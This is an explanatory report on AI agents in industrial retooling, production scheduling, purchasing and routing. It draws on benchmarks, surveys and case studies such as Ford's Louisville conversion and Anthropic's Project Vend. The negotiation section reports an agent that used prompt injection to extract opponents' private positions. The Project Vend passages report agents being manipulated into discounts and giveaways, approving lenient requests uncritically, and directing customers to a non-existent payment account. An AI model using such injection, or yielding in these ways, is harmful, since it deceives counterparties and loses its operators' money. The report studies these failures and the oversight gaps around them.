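# AI Agents in Industrial Retooling and Supply Chains: How They Work, How They Fail and Who Checks Them

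## Retooling and the authority given to software agents

Retooling means changing a plant's machines, tools, layout or control programs to make a different product or make the same one differently. Engineers and managers have long used software to plan this work, along with the schedules, purchases and shipments that keep a plant running. Some newer software can also carry out the plans. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other systems, for example by placing an order with a supplier or changing a production schedule. How much a company should let an agent do without approval depends on which systems the agent can access and how hard its mistakes are to undo, and both vary widely between kinds of industrial change.

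### A die change, a retooling and a new plant

Car body panels are made in presses, which squeeze sheet metal between shaped blocks called dies. To switch from doors to roofs, a crew or an automatic system replaces one set of dies with another. This routine switch from one product to another, without rebuilding the line, is called a changeover. On one BMW press line, the average die change took under six minutes, according to the enthusiast site BMWBlog, which let the company keep only about two days' worth of panels in stock for some vehicles. At an old body plant described in the trade magazine The Fabricator, where some presses dated from the early 1900s, the average was 55 to 60 minutes. Even at that speed, the line can return to the old dies the same afternoon.

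Ford's Louisville Assembly Plant in Kentucky is an example of large-scale retooling. In August 2025, Ford announced that it would convert the plant to electric vehicles after 70 years of building petrol ones, as Schreiner (2025) reported in *Ford’s new EV strategy includes nearly $2 billion investment in Kentucky factory*. Crews then stripped the building, and by February 2026 only an empty shell remained, according to *Ford Fathom on Track* (Newcomb, 2026), an article on Ford's own site. Ford's *The Universal Electric Vehicle Platform* puts the scrap metal at nearly 25,000 tons, in 2,618 truckloads. Ford is replacing the single assembly line with three, which build the front, the rear and the battery floor of the vehicle separately before joining them. According to Newcomb, prototypes are due in the first quarter of 2027 and customers' vehicles later that year. Newcomb mentions no AI agent,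 but the case shows how much work can follow a decision to retool.

A company can also build a new plant. The truck maker in The Fabricator's account designed a new cab, worked out the press size and force it needed, and installed hydraulic presses in a new 315,000-square-foot building. A wrong decision about retooling or a new plant can set a company back years, whereas a mistake about a die change loses minutes or hours of production.

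### The layers of factory software

Engineers sort factory software into layers by how close it is to the machines. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summarises the standard of the same name, which has five levels. Level 0 is the physical process, and Level 1 is its sensors and actuators. Control systems at Level 2 respond in fractions of a second. Level 3 runs the shop floor over hours, shifts and days, and Level 4 contains the business planning system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies. It covers the hardware and software that monitor and drive physical equipment, known as operational technology, and uses a closely related scheme to list the AI that companies use, or could use, at each level.

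| Level in CISA's scheme | What runs there | AI uses CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business | Planning and corporate systems | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of plant data |
| 3: site | Manufacturing execution systems, data archives | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 2: line or cell | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults |
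| 1: local control | Programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |

The OPC Foundation puts programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that switch machines on and off, at Level 2, while CISA puts them at Level 1. In both schemes, though, the controller is the last piece of software before something moves. When a customer orders 4,000 door panels, the business system records the order, the execution system assigns it a press, a set of dies and a slot on Tuesday morning, and the controller runs the press through its strokes.

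To move a machine directly, an agent needs to be able to send commands to a controller, or to a supervisory system that passes them on. CISA recommends that operators push data out of the plant network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems lasting access to the network. It also recommends limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in response.

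In retooling, people do physical work, such as unbolting a press, that a controller command can't do. They work from drawings, work orders and purchase orders in the upper layers, where CISA also expects to find most language models. An agent with access only to the purchasing system can order the wrong die or cancel the order for the right one, and people will then act on that mistake. Separating the plant network from the office network protects the controllers but doesn't prevent this kind of error.

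### Solvers, trained controllers and language-model agents

Companies use the word "AI" for programs that work in very different ways. The oldest kind in factory planning is a fixed optimisation program. Given a list of jobs for a press and the time it takes to switch from each job to every other, the program searches for the order with the least total switching time that meets conditions such as due dates. An engineer specifies both the quantity to minimise and the conditions. The program can only return a schedule, which can be poor if the engineer left something out.

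A controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, has no such written recipe. At each step it observes the state of the process, picks an action and receives a score *r*. Training adjusts the controller to raise the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. Engineers usually do most of this training in simulation, since early attempts would damage real equipment. They still choose the possible actions and the score, but the rule that links the controller's observations to its actions lies in numbers produced by training, and an engineer cannot learn why a valve opened by reading them.

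An agent built on a language model starts from a goal in ordinary words. The model reads the goal and any available context, picks a tool such as a database query or an order form, reads the result, and picks the next step. The range of actions the agent can take therefore depends on its tools. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as one that acts autonomously to meet specified objectives in an industrial system, and in which a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, which can be adapted to many tasks) is central to interpreting context, deciding and acting. Agents built on language models are less repeatable because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into the models, so the same input does not always produce the same response.

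Plants can combine conventional algorithms with language-model agents. Henkel and colleagues judge that the algorithms are still better for well-defined computations such as scheduling, while the agents are better at interpreting messy information. An agent might read a supplier's email about a late steel delivery, work out which jobs the delay affects, and pass the new constraints to a scheduling algorithm.

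Software agents are not new to factories. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) explains what language models change about them by distinguishing "thin" from "thick" autonomy. In older systems, which had thin autonomy, agents representing machines bid for jobs under rules that a designer had fixed in advance. They could only choose whether to bid and whether to accept or reject. An agent with thick autonomy can change the protocol itself while it runs. It may raise a need that its designer never listed, devise a workaround for a tool that has failed in a new way, or decide that a sub-goal no longer makes sense and renegotiate it. In Zhang's example, two jobs compete for the same press, and the agents split one of them across two machines.

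The distinction matters for safety because, according to Zhang, designers of the older systems largely solved their safety problems by limiting what the protocol allowed, which does not work for the newer agents. Functional safety standards are written for control logic that an engineer can analyse exhaustively, which is impossible for an agent with open-ended options. Zhang sees two ways forward, both unsolved. Standards could accept statistical evidence of safety, as has begun to happen with autonomous vehicles, or designers could confine agents to a layer above simple components that inspectors can certify in the old way. *Agent Manufacturing* is a position paper, and no deployed factory does everything in its worked example, which is a composite. The distinction still holds, though it is probably a matter of degree. An agent that can think up any number of workarounds has little freedom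 in practice if its only tool is a form with three fields.

### Four degrees of authority

The authority an owner gives an agent is separate from the agent's ability to devise plans, and it has four degrees. At the lowest, the agent only advises. It might recommend running the roof panels before the doors, and a planner makes the change or ignores the advice. An agent that acts after approval prepares the change and carries it out once a person accepts it. An agent that acts within limits needs no approval as long as it stays inside its guardrails, which are fixed limits enforced outside the agent, such as a spending cap or a permitted range of press settings. An agent that acts freely needs no approval and is limited only by the systems it can access.

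Russ Ford, an executive at the automation supplier Honeywell, distinguishes software that acts from software that only makes recommendations, which has the lowest degree of authority. "An AI copilot advises; an AI agent acts," Ford says in BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), adding that some vendors relabel advisers as agents. A single changed permission can turn an adviser into an agent. Ford would set the degree of authority task by task. An agent might update a logbook unprompted, while a change to a critical production process could require explicit human authorisation, and fixed engineering rules would limit every operational action. Honeywell sells such systems, and Ford's views are not evidence of how plants run. But they are relevant to retooling, which is likely to involve all the situations where Ford wants people to stay involved: safety-critical decisions, changes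 to a plant's operating envelope and novel situations.

Human approval is a useful check on an agent only to the extent that the approver is able to refuse its proposals. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that people without the right expertise may misread its outputs. A planner who accepts every proposal because none has gone wrong so far has in effect moved the agent up one degree of authority, regardless of the written policy.

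### What is different about machines

A bad decision about physical capital, meaning the machines, tools, buildings and vehicles used to produce and move goods, is harder to undo than a bad line in a document. Changes to physical capital happen slowly, cost a lot to reverse, and affect everything connected to the machine.

Union representatives in Louisville told the local broadcaster WDRB to expect the plant to close for eight to ten months. In any project that needs new equipment, lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, adds to the wait. An agent can issue a purchase order in a second, but the plant may not discover for half a year that the order was wrong. The delay also gives people time to cancel a wrong order if someone checks it.

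Reversing a retooling is expensive because much of the work cannot be undone. Ford poured concrete across 230,000 square feet of the Louisville floor, according to Kothari's *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. Elsewhere in Kentucky, Ford's battery joint venture with the Korean company SK On dissolved after federal incentives for electric vehicles expired, and Ford said it would convert the site to make batteries for energy storage, according to Site Selection's *Automotive assembly tree extends branches across the commonwealth*. The site may well be profitable in the new business, but Ford had to find another use for it because it could not simply be restored to its earlier state.

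The new vehicle design at Louisville changed the conveyors, the wireless network, the way workers fit seats and the training they need. CISA points out that changing a production process can also make AI models less accurate, because the models learned from data about the old process. A program that monitors a press for faults may therefore miss some after the press is replaced.

These properties make any unchecked change more damaging. The oversight gap is the difference between the number of changes agents can make and the number examined by someone able to stop them. If an agent can make 400 changes a week to schedules and orders, and planners with the power to block a change properly examine 150, the gap is 250. The company can narrow it by examining more changes, for instance through management of change, the procedure plants use to review modifications before making them. It can also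 remove permissions so that the agent can make fewer changes. The cou​nt does not reflect how serious each change is. If 249 of the unexamined changes are logbook entries and one is an order for a new set of dies, the order is the main concern. A report read after the dies have shipped does not narrow the gap, because the reader can no longer stop the order.

### How far adoption has got

Henkel and colleagues screened 2,341 publications for language-model agents in industry and analysed the 88 that described a concrete system. They graded each system on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (operational use). Of the 88 systems, 66 (75%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory prototypes and early validation. Only eight (9.1%) had evidence of reaching levels 7 to 9, and some of those may not be in daily use, because level 7 covers system prototypes.

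Most of these systems assist people. Helping users made up 30.9% of the purposes that Henkel and colleagues recorded, compared with 6.5% for planning and 4.8% for scheduling. In an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents and digital twins (computer models kept in step with a real plant), planning alone accounted for 35.6%. Only seven of the 88 papers covered logistics and supply chains.

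The 9.1% is a share of papers, so it is weak evidence of the share of factories, though Zhang cites it as a "deployment rate". Henkel and colleagues ran their search on 8 September 2025, so the survey misses more than a year of fast development. They acknowledge that companies may not describe working systems in the scientific literature, either for confidentiality or because engineers have little incentive to publish once a prototype is finished. Real deployment could therefore be much higher than the survey suggests.

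Official surveys are more recent and count firms, but they cover every kind of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey and reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from producing goods or services to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the European Union, 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*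 (2025).

US manufacturing trails these averages, or at least does not lead them. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* charts the national data by sector and places manufacturing in the lower half. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes adoption in EU manufacturing as modest and fragmented, with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead of food processing, textiles and basic metals. Manufacturing shows signs of catching up. Among the five sectors in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in manufacturing. The general business figures count a manufacturer whose sales team drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one whose agent orders steel, so they are only a rough upper limit on the use of agents.

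## How agents schedule production, buy materials and route goods

A production schedule determines which materials a plant needs and when, so changing the schedule soon changes purchases and shipments. The evidence about agents is uneven across these jobs. Researchers have tested scheduling software on hundreds of public benchmark problems. Evidence on buying comes mainly from companies' own accounts and a few small shops that agents run, and there are few measured results for agents that route goods.

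### The scheduling problem

A scheduling program takes in a list of jobs, the machines each job needs, the duration of every step and any due dates. It returns a start time for each step. In the standard version, which researchers call the job shop, each job *j* is a fixed sequence of operations, and operation *o* occupies one particular machine for a time *p*(*j*,*o*) without interruption. The program chooses the start times *s*(*j*,*o*). A job's operations must stay in sequence, and a machine can work on only one operation at a time. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, minimise the makespan, which is the time when the last operation ends:

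*C* = max [*s*(*j*,*o*) + *p*(*j*,*o*)] over all jobs and operations

No job can finish faster than its operations allow, so the length of the longest job is a lower bound on the makespan. A schedule whose makespan equals this bound is optimal.

Plants with delivery dates often care more about lateness. If job *j* finishes at *C*(*j*), is due at *d*(*j*) and has importance *w*(*j*), the program can minimise the total weighted tardiness, Σ *w*(*j*) × max[0, *C*(*j*) − *d*(*j*)]. A job that finishes early counts the same as one that finishes on time.

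The choice of objective matters even with one machine. Suppose a press has three orders, A1, B1 and A2, each taking two hours. The press is ready to make product A, switching between products takes one hour, and B1 is due at hour six.

| Sequence | A1 ends | B1 ends | A2 ends | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, A2 | hour 2 | hour 5 | hour 8 | 8 hours |
| A1, A2, B1 | hour 2 | hour 7 | hour 4 | 7 hours |
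| B1, A1, A2 | hour 6 | hour 3 | hour 8 | 8 hours |

A program that minimises only the makespan groups the A orders, finishes in seven hours and delivers B1 an hour late. If B1's due date is a fixed condition, the shortest allowed schedule takes eight hours. An engineer can also put a price on lateness. If an hour of press time costs €500 and an hour's delay to B1 costs €2,000, the on-time schedules cost €4,000 and the grouped one costs €5,500. If the delay costs only €300, the grouped schedule is cheaper, at €3,800.

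The answer also depends on how the press is set up at the start. If the press had been ready for B, running B1 first would have taken seven hours and met the due date. A program with an out-of-date record of the set-up would miss this and still return a schedule that looked reasonable.

The number of possible sequences grows from six for three orders to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

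### Solvers and dispatching rules

Exact solvers can rule out sequences without trying each one. A constraint-programming solver keeps a range of possible start times for each operation. Whenever it fixes one operation's start time, it removes the start times this makes impossible for the others, and it backtracks if an operation has none left. In the press example, B1 has to start by hour four to finish by hour six. Running both A orders first would delay B1 until hour five, so the solver can discard that sequence without working out the rest of the schedule.

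On small problems, solvers can often prove that a schedule is the best possible. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds a time-varying limit on the machines' total power draw. A constraint-programming solver proved the optimum on all 35 benchmark problems, some of which have only eight or nine jobs. A second exact method, which translates the problem into true-or-false statements, also proved the optimum on all 35 but took about ten times as long.

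Larger scheduling problems are harder to solve. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) summarises a comparison of four solvers on 332 job-shop problems, in which no solver was best throughout. OptalCP and IBM's CP Optimizer proved their schedules optimal on the most problems, while Hexaly found the best schedules for problems with tens of thousands of operations.

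A breakdown or a rush order makes the solver's schedule obsolete, so a person or program has to change the model and solve it again. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as a reason many plants use dispatching rules instead. When a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule picks one of the waiting jobs, for example the one with the shortest processing time or the most work remaining. Since the rule doesn't plan ahead, there is no schedule to redo after a breakdown.

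Dispatching rules give up some schedule quality for this speed. *SLAB* (2026) compares them on 100 orders in a model of a factory that makes prefabricated building modules. First come, first served averaged 231.2 hours for an order of ten modules, and shortest processing time first averaged 216.0 hours. A five-minute computer search cut the average to 209.5 hours and beat the shortest-time rule on 98 of the 100 orders. A plant could save more time by switching from a poor rule to a good one than by replacing the good one with a search.

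Researchers have also trained dispatching rules with reinforcement learning. The trained program makes each choice quickly and can use many features of the shop floor at once. However, *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) cites studies in which such programs often did poorly on problems that differed in size or type from their training problems. That is a serious weakness for a plant that plans to retool.

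Some published results for learned rules are also wrong, or at least don't apply to the benchmark as distributed. When Albrecht and colleagues calculated lower bounds for job shops with transport robots, ten results reported for one learned rule fell below them, which is impossible for a valid schedule. The rule's developers had not published their schedules, so nobody could find the error directly. A plant can catch invalid schedules by running each one through a separate checking program before using it.

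### Language models as schedulers and programmers

A language model can write a schedule directly from a written description, without a solver. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems, including job shops, projects with limited resources and nurses' rosters. On average, only 15.2% of the schedules met all the mandatory constraints. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 55.9%. It produced valid schedules for all 123 medium and hard job-shop problems, for which seven other models produced none. But it produced valid schedules for only 4% of the hardest single-mode project problems. Even a valid schedule may be a bad one, because a job-shop schedule can meet every constraint by running the jobs one after another while most machines sit idle.

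Sharma and Sharma also reworded the problems without changing their content, and the models produced valid schedules less often. Reordering the conditions had the clearest effect, so a planner who lists the same orders in a different sequence could get a worse schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Choosing one job at a time is easier for a language model. Cao and colleagues tested this approach on 70 simulated problems with machine breakdowns and newly arriving jobs. Ten models, most of them small or cheap versions, produced schedules that took on average 1.01% to 1.93% longer than the best found by any method. For 24 fixed dispatching rules, the gap ranged from 1.11% to 51.52%, so the models avoided very poor schedules but did not clearly beat a good rule. More information did not always help. One model set-up averaged 0.65% longer than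 the best schedule when given a short statistical summary of the shop floor, and 1.66% longer when also given full details of the problem's structure.

Agents can instead leave the search to a solver. The agent reads the planner's description, writes the problem as variables and conditions, and turns these into code that the solver runs. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues tried this on six problems, including a bottling line with cleaning between products, a machining workshop with due dates, and a moulding plant where each job could run only on presses that held its mould. A single request to a language model produced a correct, working program in 8 of 54 attempts. A team of agents that could look up the solver's documentation succeeded in 32 of 54, including 29 of the 36 attempts on the four simpler problems.

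On those simpler problems, the models nearly always described the scheduling problem correctly and then made mistakes in the code. Each program had one chance to run, so an agent that can read an error message and try again should do better. Trying again won't help if the program runs without errors but solves a slightly different problem. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also looked for this mistake and could detect it because they had the right answer to each problem, which a plant does not have for next week's schedule.

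In the most ambitious arrangement, the agent writes the solver itself. Albrecht and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a job-shop scheduling problem with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines, 100,000 operations and no known optimum. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can be shorter. In the best session, the agent first wrote programs that tried to shorten a complete schedule, but they got stuck near 592,865. After 42 minutes, it switched to setting a target schedule length and looking for any schedule that met it without two operations overlapping on a machine.

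The target gives every operation a window. If job *j* has total length *L*(*j*), and *e*(*j*,*o*) is when operation *o* would start if the job never waited, then

*e*(*j*,*o*) ≤ *s*(*j*,*o*) ≤ *e*(*j*,*o*) + *T* − *L*(*j*)

A job with ten hours of work and a 12-hour target has two hours to spare. If one of its operations can start at hour four at the earliest, that operation's start window runs from hour four to hour six. The agent's program repeatedly picked two overlapping operations and moved one, shifting the other operations in that job where necessary. Each time it removed all the overlaps, it lowered the target and continued.

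The session reached 527,000 in under two hours and cost $10.07. In later 30-minute runs on 16 processor cores, the program reached 525,515, which is 0.62% above the lower bound. Under the same limits on the same workstation, Hexaly ended 3.31% above the bound and CP Optimizer 3.97%. The agent's unchanged program also beat the best known schedules for the other nine problems in the family.

This is strong evidence that an agent can write an excellent scheduling program, but the benchmark is unlike most factories. Its machines are idle about 90% of the time, and the agent took advantage of that. Albrecht and colleagues warn that industrial problems are often less regular and have additional constraints. Results also varied widely across the 16 sessions. One produced no schedule, and the others ranged from 527,000 to 554,332. A plant would do better to keep and test one good program than to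 ask an agent for a new schedule every morning, because engineers can read the program and repeat its runs with the same settings.

### From forecast to payment

A buying agent starts from the production schedule, the list of parts in each product and a forecast of later demand. For a part in regular use, the standard calculation is the reorder point, the stock level at which the plant should place a new order:

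*R* = *dL* + *zσ*√*L*

Here *d* is average daily use, *L* is the lead time in days, *σ* is the standard deviation of daily use, and *z* is higher the more protection the plant wants against running out. The first term covers expected use while the plant waits for delivery, and the second is safety stock. Suppose a press shop uses 20 steel coils a day on average, with a standard deviation of five, and delivery takes nine days. With *z* at 1.65, which avoids shortages in about 95% of order cycles, the reorder point is 180 + 25 = 205 coils.

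The formula assumes that use varies independently from day to day and that the lead time is constant. If the supplier's lead time rises to 16 days, the reorder point should rise to 353 coils. An agent that still assumes nine days will reorder when 205 coils remain. Those will last about ten days, so the presses will stand idle for nearly six days until the delivery arrives. The agent must also count coils already on order. Buyers who overlook them order twice, as players often do in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain.

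Large retailers already automate this step. Dollar General announced in August 2026 that it would use RELEX Solutions software for forecasting and restocking at more than 21,000 stores (Blake, 2026, *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow*). The announcement describes a plan, so it isn't evidence of results.

Next, the agent chooses a supplier. The lowest quote can cost more overall if the supplier's lead time is longer or less predictable, because the plant must then keep more safety stock. The agent and the supplier negotiate price, quantity, delivery and payment terms, and a contract or purchase order makes the terms binding. After delivery, the buyer compares the invoice with the order and the record of goods received, and pays if all three match.

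An agent might be allowed to calculate reorder points freely and negotiate within a price limit, but have no access to payments. It can still commit the company if it can sign contracts. If it signs for the wrong steel, blocking the payment won't correct the mistake and will add a legal dispute.

### Automated negotiation

About 20% of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it saved, so Walmart tried a chatbot that negotiated with the suppliers' staff through text messages.

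The pilot invited about 100 suppliers and began with things Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser that quotes the Harvard Business Review article, reports an agreement rate of 64%, against a target of 20%, and says negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. Its buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the scenarios behind the chatbot's scripts, so the software had much less freedom than a language-model agent.

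Companies have since given negotiation software very different degrees of authority. The table includes the Walmart pilot, examples from *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* by MIT's centre for transportation and logistics (CTL), and a claim by Pactum, which sells negotiation software and lists Walmart as a customer.

| Company | Authority | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | A human expert approves the final agreement | Better prices after more rounds with the same supplier |
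| Vodafone | Semi-autonomous, for maintenance and operations contracts | "Significant savings" |
| Walmart | Scripts in the pilot; later, no human approval for restocking terms on some low-margin goods | 64% agreement and 1.5% savings in the pilot |
| Honeywell | Autonomous, according to Pactum | More than 2,500 negotiations and 10% better payment terms, according to Pactum |

The Walmart pilot has the clearest figures, but they come without a control group of similar suppliers who negotiated with people. The pilot saved 1.5%. Blake reports that the consultancy BCG attributes much larger cost reductions, of 15% to 45%, to AI in purchasing. BCG's range also includes savings from other changes, such as better forecasts and simpler specifications, so it isn't a fair estimate of what a negotiating agent would save.

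Suppliers can use agents as well. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes MIT-led research in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better than cold ones, and other agents often walked away from one instructed to care only about winning. Another successful agent got its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions by using prompt injection, which means inserting text that the other agent treats as an instruction.

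A purchasing agent that knows the company's maximum price could reveal it in the same way. The company could instead keep the maximum in a separate program that only accepts or rejects proposed deals, so that the agent never has the figure. A supplier might still work out the limit from repeated offers, but this would take longer and leave a record.

### Project Vend

The most detailed public account of an agent buying and selling real goods describes a small shop in the lunchroom of the AI developer Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop, which had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to restock and what to charge. It could change prices itself, but people had to put the goods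 on the shelves. It ordered those goods by writing to a wholesaler and was not told that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

Claudius was reasonably good at routine purchasing. It found suppliers for unusual items and ordered more when stock ran low. It was much worse at pricing. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's largest fall in value came from buying many metal cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

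Customers could also persuade Claudius easily. It offered employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. It could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment from customers before placing an order. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before buying. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

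Anthropic required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this simple procedure one of the most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers had started to tire of asking for discounts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

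Anthropic had less success when it added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A company that uses one agent to approve another's purchases could have the same problem.

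The agents also needed people to tell them things they had not looked up. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test the system, the journalists talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

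Andon Labs, which also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the vending shop, has since moved on to larger businesses. Its agent Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna placed large unnecessary orders, including the one in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September, the store was losing money fast, according to SFGATE's account of a visit, relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These businesses use a lead agent that oversees others for purchasing, customers and logistics, according to Fortune (2026), so dividing up the work has not been enough to prevent bad orders.

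The example closest to a factory's problems is the café agent described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). According to the Andon Labs account quoted there, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The agent also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A plant's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it ordered a grade of steel that the presses could not form.

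Industrial buyers have several protections that Claudius lacked at first, including cost records, lists of approved suppliers and spending limits. Few of their suppliers will spend an afternoon trying to get free goods from an agent, but suppliers have a financial reason to push for better terms and are better at it than most office workers. An industrial order can also be thousands of times larger than one of Claudius's orders. Project Vend is therefore useful evidence of how purchasing agents fail, but it doesn't show how often they would fail in a plant or how much the failures would cost.

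### Routing and rerouting

A routing program takes as input a depot, the quantity each customer needs, a set of vehicles that can each carry at most *Q*, and the cost *c*(*i*,*j*) of driving from *i* to *j*. It sets *x*(*i*,*j*) to 1 if a vehicle drives directly from *i* to *j*, and to 0 otherwise. In a basic version, the program minimises the total cost, Σ *c*(*i*,*j*) × *x*(*i*,*j*), while ensuring that each customer gets one visit, every route starts and ends at the depot, and no vehicle carries more than *Q*. It produces a list of stops for each vehicle. Delivery windows and limits on drivers' hours add conditions.

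Inside a plant, routing and scheduling have to be planned together, because a machine can't start until a vehicle brings the parts. Albrecht and colleagues gave an agent scheduling problems with two transport robots. The agent found that in good schedules the robots were almost never idle, and that their trips largely determined the makespan, the total time needed to finish all the jobs. It wrote a program that exchanged and reordered trips, as delivery planners do. On the largest of the ten main problems, the program reduced the makespan from the best published value of 525 to 499, and it improved on the valid published results for six others.

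The same program did worse on problems where processing took much longer than transport. A published method that uses CP Optimizer beat it on 20 of 21 such problems. Retooling can change the balance between processing and transport times. If new presses work twice as fast, the vehicles may become the bottleneck, and a scheduling program that an agent wrote for the old presses may no longer be the right one.

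After a disruption, the planning software has to start from where the goods are now. It treats whatever can no longer change as fixed, such as the load of a truck that has already left. It then updates the travel times and closed routes and calculates a new plan. Besides new routes, the options may include another carrier, another supplier or stock from a different warehouse.

Suppose a border closure delays a truckload of brackets, which will now arrive in six days, and the plant has enough for four. The assembly line would stop for two days, which would cost €50,000 a day. Air freight costs €30,000 and takes three days, so an agent would save €70,000 by booking it. But if the stock record is wrong and the plant has a week's supply, the agent has wasted €30,000. The calculation is trivial compared with scheduling a job shop, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the records are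 right.

Agents could make this kind of decision much faster than people who have to pass information between departments. Gieger and Metzger (2026) say in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that the time between detecting a disruption and acting on it can now be minutes instead of days. Metzger works for SAP, which sells supply chain software, and the article doesn't support the claim with measurements from a deployment.

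Microsoft is the most prominent company example, though its evidence is also weak. Blake reports, from the company's account, that Microsoft uses more than 25 agents in its supply chain to detect freight errors, anticipate shortages and make routine logistics decisions. Microsoft also says that planning cycles that once took months now run weekly or daily. Its customer Dow, the chemical company, uses separate agents to check freight invoices. Blake's article gives no error rate for the agents and no comparison with the earlier process. It cites a BCG survey on AI in logistics, in which 97% of executives called AI a strategic priority but only 13% reported a measurable financial effect.

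Letting an agent check invoices is much safer than letting it redirect shipments, because the company can dispute a wrong charge later, but a truck sent to the wrong plant has to drive back. Fast rerouting can also be less effective when many companies use similar software. Gieger and Metzger warn that the companies' agents could all turn to the same suppliers and carriers. In the bracket example, the €30,000 price for air freight might no longer be available by the time the tenth plant tries to book it.

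## How agents redesign products, lines and plants

Retooling changes the plant itself, which scheduling, buying and routing programs mostly take as given. Engineers do it in six steps. They record what is there, generate alternatives, simulate them, choose one, turn it into purchase orders and controller code, and install and test the equipment. Companies now sell AI for most of these steps, and nearly all the published results come from those companies or their customers. An error at one step can carry through to the next, so recording the wrong speed for a machine can lead to the wrong machine being installed.

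### Recording the existing plant

Many projects start with a digital twin, a computer model of the existing plant that is kept up to date with live data. Engineers build it from drawings, laser scans of the building, machine speeds, breakdown records, and the routes that pallets and people take. In January 2026, Siemens announced Digital Twin Composer, a program for this work (Siemens, 2026). It places the model in a 3D scene with live engineering data, which users can move backwards and forwards in time to see the effects of a change.

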